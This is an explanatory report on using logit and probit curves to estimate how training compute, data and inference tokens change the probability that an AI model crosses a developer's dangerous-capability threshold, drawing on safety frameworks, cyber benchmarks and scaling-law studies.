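# Estimating how compute and data change the probability that an AI model passes a capability threshold

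## Capability thresholds, scaling inputs and S-shaped probability curves

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as substantial help to a novice attacker, at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards. Leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers include such thresholds in their published safety policies. The probability that a new model reaches a threshold depends in part on its scaling inputs, the quantities that developers increase to improve a model: training compute, training data, or the number of tokens (short chunks of text) that the finished model may use on a task. Forecasters convert these inputs into a probability with S-shaped curves, chiefly the logit and the probit. Biologists and economists have long used the same curves for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a dose of poison kills an insect or whether a person takes a job.

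### Thresholds, and why developers want warning of them

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, where the upper level for cybersecurity is Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them at every level of severity. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model named Astra met this definition, the first it had placed at that level.

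People judged that Astra had passed the threshold, using several kinds of evidence, including test scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have trained on material from the test. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In trials led by human experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and chained them into full break-ins.

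Other thresholds leave even more to judgment. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has one threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy does not define "significantly" with a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies and found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A curve can give the probability of passing a threshold only if the threshold is clearly defined.

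Astra's history also shows why developers would want a forecast. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company reported that after a few days of testing it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and over the following weeks it delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards on a Critical model during development, regardless of release plans, so tests on a model that already exists may come too late to be fully useful. A developer could make an estimate from planned inputs months earlier, after choosing the size of a training run and before starting it.

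Some developers and lawmakers may soon need estimates before training begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed the training of its next model from November to January to meet higher safety and security standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for legislation that would make companies assess risks before they start training a frontier model, when there is no model to test.

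Anthropic has already acted on one forecast of this general kind. Its policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company treats as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress and automated research is a plausible main cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a share-sale filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

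Numerical forecasts have proved harder. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold margin, called a "scaling buffer". In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

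OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, traced the company's models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell steadily, and abilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics appeared along the way, but Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and feedback to solve problems and write code. Both points limit what a probability curve can do. Such a curve describes one ability that someone has already named and knows how to test, so it cannot predict abilities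 that nobody has thought of.

### Training compute and the log scale

Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to make a model, is the input forecasters use most. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would take roughly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 such chips together would take under twelve days.

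Developers usually keep these training compute totals secret, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some far less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some legislators have made 10^26 FLOP the point at which their rules begin to apply.

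Forecasters' curves usually use the base-10 logarithm of FLOP, written x below, rather than the raw number, so 10^24 FLOP becomes x = 24. Each increase of one in x is a tenfold increase in FLOP, or one order of magnitude, and a doubling of FLOP raises x by about 0.301. On a chart of raw FLOP running up to 10^28, every model below 10^27 would fall in the first tenth of the axis.

The log scale also matches the way developers grow their models, which is by multiplication. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute and improves its algorithms enough to get three times as much out of each operation. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, then grows ninefold. Twice the usual rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year, not 18-fold, because an 81-fold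 gain is a step of about 1.91 on a base-10 log scale, twice the step of about 0.95 for a ninefold gain.

A curve in x treats the steps from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP as equal, although the second adds a thousand times as many operations. This assumption has to be checked against data on real performance.

### Why a straight line fails

The simplest way to link x to the probability of passing, p, is a straight line, p = a + b·x, in which p rises by the same amount b with each order of magnitude. Economists call this the linear probability model, but it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Binary Outcome Models*, a chapter of online course notes in econometrics, illustrates this with made-up figures for whether people work or look for work. The model gives a sensible probability of 0.8 for a 40-year-old woman without a degree, but an impossible 1.1 for a 40-year-old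 male graduate.

The same fault appears with real data. In the notes, a line fitted to records of *Titanic* passengers gives a 55-year-old man in third class a survival probability of −2.6%, while a logit gives 4.6% and a probit 4.3%. For a 25-year-old woman in first class, the line gives 95% and both curves give 91%, so the choice of model matters less. But forecasters of dangerous capabilities often care about small probabilities, where the line can give negative values.

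A straight line's constant effect is as unrealistic as its impossible values. If a model is far too weak to attempt a task, ten times as much compute may leave it still far too weak. If a model is already almost certain to pass, more compute can barely raise the probability. The effect of compute therefore has to be small when the probability is near 0 or 1 and larger in between.

### From probability to log-odds

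The logit model also uses a straight line, but applies it to a quantity derived from the odds. The odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one pass for every four failures, and a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, but they cannot fall below 0.

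Taking the natural logarithm removes the lower limit as well. The log-odds are 0 when the probability is one half, about −1.39 when it is 0.2, and about +1.39 when it is 0.8. They can take any value, positive or negative, so a straight line can run through them without producing nonsense:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x

The expression on the right is the index, the linear combination of inputs that the curve turns into a probability. A forecaster with figures for training data as well would add another term to it, with its own coefficient. Solving the equation for p gives the logistic S-curve:

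p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))

Here exp(z) means the constant 2.718… raised to the power z. The curve's midpoint is the value of x at which the probability is 50%. The index is zero there, so x = −a/b. The curve's slope is the coefficient b, and a larger slope means a steeper climb around the midpoint.

The probit model has the same index and a different S-curve:

p = Φ(a + b·x)

The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative normal curve. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to the left of z. It is one half at z = 0, about 0.16 at −1 and about 0.98 at +2, and it is always between 0 and 1.

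The probit and logit models can both be derived by assuming that each AI model has a latent ability, an unobserved score equal to the index plus a random disturbance that represents everything the inputs leave out. The AI model passes if its score is above zero. If the disturbances follow the bell curve, the probit formula gives the probability of passing. If they follow the logistic distribution, which looks similar but has heavier tails, the logit formula does. The randomness reflects the forecaster's ignorance, since a finished model either has the capability or lacks it.

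### An invented example

Numbers make the shape easier to grasp. The following curve is invented, and describes no real AI model and no real threshold:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5)))

The curve's slope is 3 and its midpoint is 10^26.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^26. The table gives the invented probabilities at five levels of compute, each ten times the one before.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-odds, 3(x − 26.5) | Odds of passing | Probability of passing | Rise from the row above |
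|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | −7.5 | 1 to 1,808 | 0.06% | – |
| 10^25 | −4.5 | 1 to 90 | 1.1% | 1 point |
| 10^26 | −1.5 | 1 to 4.5 | 18% | 17 points |
| 10^27 | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 64 points |
| 10^28 | +4.5 | 90 to 1 | 99% | 17 points |

The log-odds rise by exactly 3 from each row to the next, so the odds grow by the same factor, about 20, each time. The probability rises unevenly. The first tenfold increase in compute adds one percentage point (the unit for differences between probabilities), while the step from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP adds 64. The last step uses ten times as many extra operations as the one before it but adds about a quarter as much probability. On this curve, the effect of another tenfold increase therefore depends on the starting point, as does the marginal effect, the rate at which the probability changes at that point.

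A straight line through the two middle values, 18% and 82%, would give about −45% at 10^25 FLOP and 145% at 10^28.

The table also applies to safety margins such as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, which is a step of about 0.78 in x. On the invented curve, a sixfold increase from 10^25 FLOP raises the probability from 1.1% to about 10%, and one from 10^26 FLOP raises it from 18% to about 70%. A margin defined only as a multiple of compute can therefore allow very different amounts of risk, depending on where the last tested model sits on the curve.

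A probit can closely match the invented logit curve near the midpoint. With the same midpoint and a slope of 1.76, the probit gives 19% at 10^26 FLOP, where the logit gives 18%. The slopes differ because the two curves measure the index in different units, so it is a mistake to compare their raw coefficients. The probabilities differ much more far from the midpoint. At 10^25 FLOP the probit gives 0.4% and the logit gives 1.1%. At 10^24 the probit gives about 0.0005%, a hundredth of the logit's 0.06%. Test results from models near the midpoint would hardly distinguish the two curves, so a forecast of a tiny probability for a small model depends heavily on the choice of curve.

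## Defining the event, the inputs and the sample

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to decide which event the probability refers to, which scaling inputs go into the index and which models supply the data. These decisions can matter as much as the choice between a logit and a probit.

### Three numbers that people call a probability

A task success rate is the share of repeated attempts at one task that a model completes. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that it solves. A forecast probability is a forecaster's confidence that a model is over a capability threshold. P(pass) on the invented curve is a forecast probability. Its value of 18% at 10^26 FLOP means that if the forecaster rated many models at 18%, about 18 in every 100 should turn out to be over the threshold. It does not mean that such a model would solve 18% of the tasks in a test.

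One cybersecurity test shows how far these numbers can differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps (69%) on average, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten runs per model are too few to be sure that the models differ, since two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of these figures is the probability that either model has reached a level such as OpenAI's Critical, which concerns real, well-defended systems.

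A 60% benchmark score is not the same as a 60% chance of passing a capability threshold. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a model passes the threshold if it solves enough of them. The table compares three hypothetical models, each with an expected score of 60%.

| Model | Chance of solving at least 8 tasks | Chance of solving at least 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the same six tasks every time | 0% | 100% |
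| Has a separate 60% chance on each task | 17% | 83% |
| Not yet trained; the forecaster thinks it equally likely to solve exactly 4, 6 or 8 tasks | 33% | 67% |

The probability that a model passes depends on where the threshold is set, how consistently the model performs and how much the forecaster knows about the model, none of which can be determined from the score alone.

According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a wholly correct answer, can make smooth gains in per-step reliability look like a sudden threshold. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps in an attack. It finishes the attack 3% of the time if that chance is 90%, 19% if it is 95%, and 72% if it is 99%. A forecaster who defines the event as finishing the attack will therefore see a much steeper rise than one who measures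 the average number of steps completed.

### From words to a measurable event

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds as levels at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. It describes a common method for setting and testing them. Analysts work out who might cause the harm and how, choose a threshold on that basis, and then design tests to detect when a model is getting close to it. DeepMind expects thresholds to change as society adapts to AI, so a forecast should state which version of a threshold it refers to.

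Most companies have not attached numbers to their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies they reviewed 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. A typical phrase was "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra ability that AI gives a person. OpenAI was a partial exception, because one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generational gain, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft policy but removed them from the final version. The review scored only what companies wrote in these policies, so some may use numbers internally. It also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

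Companies' thresholds also describe different kinds of event. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level, the level below Critical, without meeting DeepMind's threshold. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A forecast of "passing the cyber threshold" is incomplete unless it names the company and the level.

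Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all companies could share. A model would need extra safeguards if its rate of finishing the 32-step attack was distinguishable from zero. The token limit, supporting software and number of runs would be fixed in advance. They chose zero because no model had finished the attack before 2026, and because any other cut-off, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. They would require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result.

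That last condition adds no protection, because the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. The number of runs therefore strongly affects whether a model triggers the rule. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Still, a forecaster could put a probability on "at least one full completion in ten runs, with 100 million tokens per run".

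The threshold can also be a benchmark score, as in *pre frontier safety framework*, a template policy on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The template sets the scores conservatively because benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities. A company that adopted it would also promise to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the scores.

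### Mapping test results to an attacker's chance of success

A high benchmark score is worrying only if it means someone could do more harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that capability scores are inputs to a model of risk, not its output. Researchers at their organisation, SaferAI, have tried to connect capability to harm by asking experts how much an AI model of a given ability would help an attacker.

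*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used targeted emails to get into a large company's systems and must now develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

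The researchers measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve a puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest puzzle the criminals' AI model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The experts, split into two groups, had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve through the estimates, giving less weight to those on which the experts disagreed.

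The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These estimates come from very few people. The team invited twenty experts, but only seven answered every question, and the team excluded two of those for misreading the questions. The remaining experts were in two groups, whose average final estimates for the first four puzzles also differed.

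| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve (time of fastest human team) | Group A, three experts | Group B, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition puzzles were too neat to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. The disagreement could decide whether a model counts as dangerous. If a government set a threshold at a ten-point rise in the attackers' chance of success, from 25% to 35%, a model that could solve the 42-minute puzzle would pass it on Group A's estimates, while even a model that could solve the 244-minute puzzle would fall short on Group B's. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles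 would not settle the question, and they recommend more direct evidence, such as experiments that compare how people perform with and without AI.

The pilot had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Human solving time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Group A's average estimate was lower for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one member explained that the longer puzzle seemed more tedious but less creative. It was also unclear whether "can solve" meant solving a puzzle once or consistently.

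SaferAI later tightened the procedure. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a model solves a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones, and mostly fails at harder ones. Experts also give their lowest and highest plausible values and say how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every AI model, which is not quite true. A forecaster who has only a benchmark score must therefore estimate which task marks the limit of the model's ability.

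Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the procedure to nine kinds of attack. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part, and this panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both covered, the model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. No data exist to show whether the humans or the model were more accurate, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

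The map also has an upper limit. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the map could capture little further progress. A forecaster would need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates. Even an up-to-date map would only link ability to harm, so someone starting from compute would still have to predict the hardest task that a planned model will solve.

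### Choosing and measuring the inputs

The main advantage of regulating compute is that people can measure and limit it before there is a model to test, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. But "compute" can refer to several quantities, and forecasters need to use the same one for every model.

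Raw training compute is the plain count of operations. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) uses a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute and data are separate inputs, but they tend to rise together because compute depends on the number of tokens. A forecaster who uses tokens as an input should say whether text the model sees twice counts once or twice.

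The other way to estimate raw compute is to multiply the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on models made by continued training, gives such an estimate for each stage of training. The total for its larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what the developers would have got by assuming that the chips ran at 30% of top speed throughout. A forecaster who understated compute by that factor for a model at the midpoint of the invented curve would estimate a probability of 26% instead of 50%.

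The total also includes reinforcement-learning compute. In the *Thomson* model, one reinforcement-learning stage and the continued training on text together accounted for 85% of the compute. A forecaster who counted only pretraining for some models and all stages for others would be comparing different quantities.

Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) warns that the link between raw compute and capability changes as algorithms improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents effective compute as a way to measure that improvement. Suppose the invented curve used effective compute, and a developer's algorithms got three times as much out of each operation as those of a chosen base year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then count as 3 × 10^26, and the probability of passing would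 be 48% instead of 18%. But effective compute is always an estimate, and it depends on the base year and the method used to measure the gain.

The same model can do better when allowed more tokens per task, so compute used after training also affects whether it passes. Laws mostly don't account for this. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, but has no equivalent rule for compute used to run them. The sensible unit to forecast is a model with a stated token allowance.

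Release date is a stand-in for everything that improves over time, including compute, data and algorithms, and it sometimes predicts performance about as well as compute does. But a developer cannot use a curve based on dates to predict how well a model from a smaller training run would perform.

Release date is the only one of these inputs that is routinely public for frontier models, the most advanced ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that companies do not necessarily disclose exact training compute or even track it. Anthropic's recent disclosure gave only an upper limit on training compute for most of its 2026 models. Developers also seldom publish their training tokens or reinforcement-learning compute, so outsiders have to estimate both, as well as effective compute. Tokens per task are easier to find out, because testers set the allowance and can report it.

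### Choosing the models

A sample of only frontier models resembles the model that the forecaster cares about. But there are few frontier models and their compute often varies little, which makes the slope hard to estimate. Choosing models because they scored well also biases the estimate, since it leaves out large models that did badly. A sample of all models covers a wider range of compute, but it includes many old, specialised or poorly trained models that may be weak evidence of what a leading developer could achieve.

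Some researchers use all models but focus on the best performers at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. It fits an S-shaped curve to the upper end of benchmark scores at each level of pretraining compute, whereas an ordinary regression would follow the average. The upper end may be more relevant to safety, because an average model can be harmless when a well-made one trained with the same compute is dangerous.

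Leaving out small models can also hide risks. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people had thought necessary.

The sample needs to include some models that passed. For example, no model had finished the 32-step network attack before 2026, so a logit for that task using earlier results would have been fitted only to failures, pushing the estimated probability towards zero at every level of compute.

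Many models in a large sample also share a base model, which developers trained further to make each one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes several ways to raise a model's ability while saving training compute, including fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. If a forecaster recorded only the compute for fine-tuning, the new model would seem to have gained its abilities with almost no compute, so the forecaster also has to count the compute used to train the base model.

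Models with a common base are not independent observations either, since they inherit many of the same strengths and weaknesses. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation between members of a family. With 40 models in eight families of five and a correlation of 0.8, the sample carries about as much information as 9.5 independent models. An ordinary logit would treat all 40 as independent and give a margin of error that is much too narrow. The forecaster could keep one model from each family, or use standard errors that allow for the grouping. Both remedies require knowing which models share a base, and developers do not always disclose this.

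### No published regression of threshold status on compute

The most direct approach would be to record whether each model passes a given capability threshold and fit a logit or probit with compute as the input. A short literature search in December 2026 found no published study that does this, but it could have missed work that uses different terms.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the closest match, but it predicts benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does fit a logistic regression with FLOP as the input, but its "threshold" is the level of compute that separates the data used to fit a scaling law from the data used to check it. Success means that the scaling law's predictions were off by less than 10% on average, a criterion unrelated to dangerous abilities.

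Such a study would be hard to do now because compute figures are scarce, threshold decisions rest partly on judgment, and few models have reached the highest levels. Researchers have far more data on test scores, so they can first model how scores vary with compute and then compare the scores with a threshold.

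## Fitting performance to compute

To fit a curve to many models' test scores and compute estimates, a researcher has to decide whether it should follow the average model or the strongest ones, and whether it should describe a whole benchmark, a single question, or tasks of a given length. Researchers have chosen differently, and their choices affect how a forecaster can use the curve.

### Direct and two-step fits

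The most direct method plots benchmark scores against log compute and fits one S-curve to them. David Owen did this in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), using BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the observation that scores rise along a rough S-curve, both with compute and over time. Owen could predict the average over many tasks but not results on individual tasks. This limits the method's use for forecasting capability thresholds, which may depend on a few hard tasks.

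Ho and colleagues also note that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. The invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), is an example if it is read as the success rate on one task. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials on each of two models, and the model trained with 10^25 FLOP passes 11 times. If the model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes once, a logit curve through the two results has its midpoint at about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If it passes twice, the midpoint moves to about 4 × 10^27. One extra pass in 1,000 trials shifts the estimate almost sixfold, and both estimates are above the true midpoint of 3.2 × 10^26.

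Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared direct fits with a method that has an extra step. They measured compute as "scaled" FLOP, as Owen had done. Developers often train a small model on more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run, and its raw FLOP then overstates its ability. To correct for this, the researchers used a known equation for pretraining loss, L, in terms of the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

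L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The researchers calculated each model's loss, then found the smallest amount of compute that could have achieved it.

They also kept only frontier models when fitting scores to an input. A model counted as frontier if no model with less compute, or with an earlier release date when date was the input, had a higher score. The direct fit is then a logistic curve:

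score = σ(a·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

The two-step fit first predicts a general measure of ability, z, with a straight line, and then predicts the score from z with an S-curve:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in x with slope e·c. The invented curve's slope of 3, for example, could come from ability rising by 1.5 units per order of magnitude of compute and the log-odds rising by 2 per unit of ability. The extra step therefore keeps the curve logistic but changes which data determine it. The researchers fitted the straight line only to frontier models and the S-curve to every model, assuming that ability translates into scores in the same way for weak and strong models.

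They tried two measures of ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models with Elo ratings and scores on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the earlier groups to predict each later one in turn. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points. This measures the typical size of a miss, giving more weight to large misses.

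| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from log compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step routes and slightly worse in the direct one. Much of its overall advantage comes from compute's poor result through Elo, and the researchers warn that errors based on so few frontier models are noisy. Compute did better in a separate test that scored predictions for all the models, not only those at the frontier. There, a direct S-curve in log compute had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for one in release date. This is probably because developers release small, weak models all the time, so a recent date is little evidence that an ordinary model performs well. At the frontier, release date reflects both growth in compute and better algorithms.

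For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict benchmark scores. This was the second-best method, but they chose it because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. They predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects, and Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Both benchmarks appear widely in safety discussions. For each, they made one forecast for a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files, and another based on the best public results.

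| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple scaffold | Forecast from the best public results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The forecast from the best results was somewhat too high for software and too low for Cybench. Anthropic announced about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest scores by the forecast date. On Cybench, the researchers expected the best systems to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, but Anterola and colleagues put the best models at about 93% by July 2026. Log-odds rise in a straight line with date under this method, so forecasts of 66% for January and 90% for December imply roughly 82% for July. These comparisons are approximate because testers use different scaffolds and allow different numbers of attempts.

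The researchers had warned that their method might be too cautious because they counted only pretraining compute and almost all their data came from models that did not use long chains of reasoning. The Cybench result fits that warning, but the SWE-bench Verified result does not.

The gap between the two versions of each forecast also affects curves fitted to compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public scaffold, with no change in training compute. Someone who mixed both kinds of scaffold in one fit could mistake the effect of a better scaffold for an effect of compute, or miss a real effect of compute because the larger models had worse scaffolds.

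### Fitting the upper edge

A frontier made of record scores is sensitive to outliers. Zhang and colleagues cite a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model that scored 83% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and 48% on competition mathematics, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Record scores also tend to rise when people train more models, even if methods don't improve.

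Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, using a four-parameter curve:

q(x) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·x)

Here 98% of models with that compute should score at or below q(x). The curve's floor is y₀ and its ceiling is y₀ + L. Because b cannot be negative, the curve never falls as compute rises. A separate floor and ceiling are useful because a model can score above zero by guessing, and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

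To push the curve to the upper edge, the researchers used a penalty called pinball loss. The penalty for each model is 0.98 times its distance from the curve if it is above the curve, and 0.02 times that distance if it is below. A model above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the total penalty as a model the same distance below, and the curve with the lowest total leaves about 2% of models above it.

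The fitted curves gave these scores at 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th-percentile score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning over several steps in stories | 54% |
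| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The researchers checked the curves by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. Coverage error is the difference between the share of newer models that fall below the curve and the intended 98%. This error was within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. It averaged 2.2 points across all six, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that does not vary with compute.

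Coverage is a lenient test, since most models fall below any high line. The S-curve did about a fifth better than the flat line on pinball loss, which also reflects how far each model is from the curve. The check covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. It supports using the curve for later models trained with similar amounts of compute, but it is not evidence that the curve holds for a training run larger than any in the data.

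The main exception was mathematics, where more of the newer models than intended scored above the earlier curve on MATH Level 5. A second analysis included release time and the number of parameters. For models with 13 billion parameters, it estimated that the 98th-percentile score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who relied on an early curve would have thought that small models were well below a mathematics threshold when they were about to cross it.

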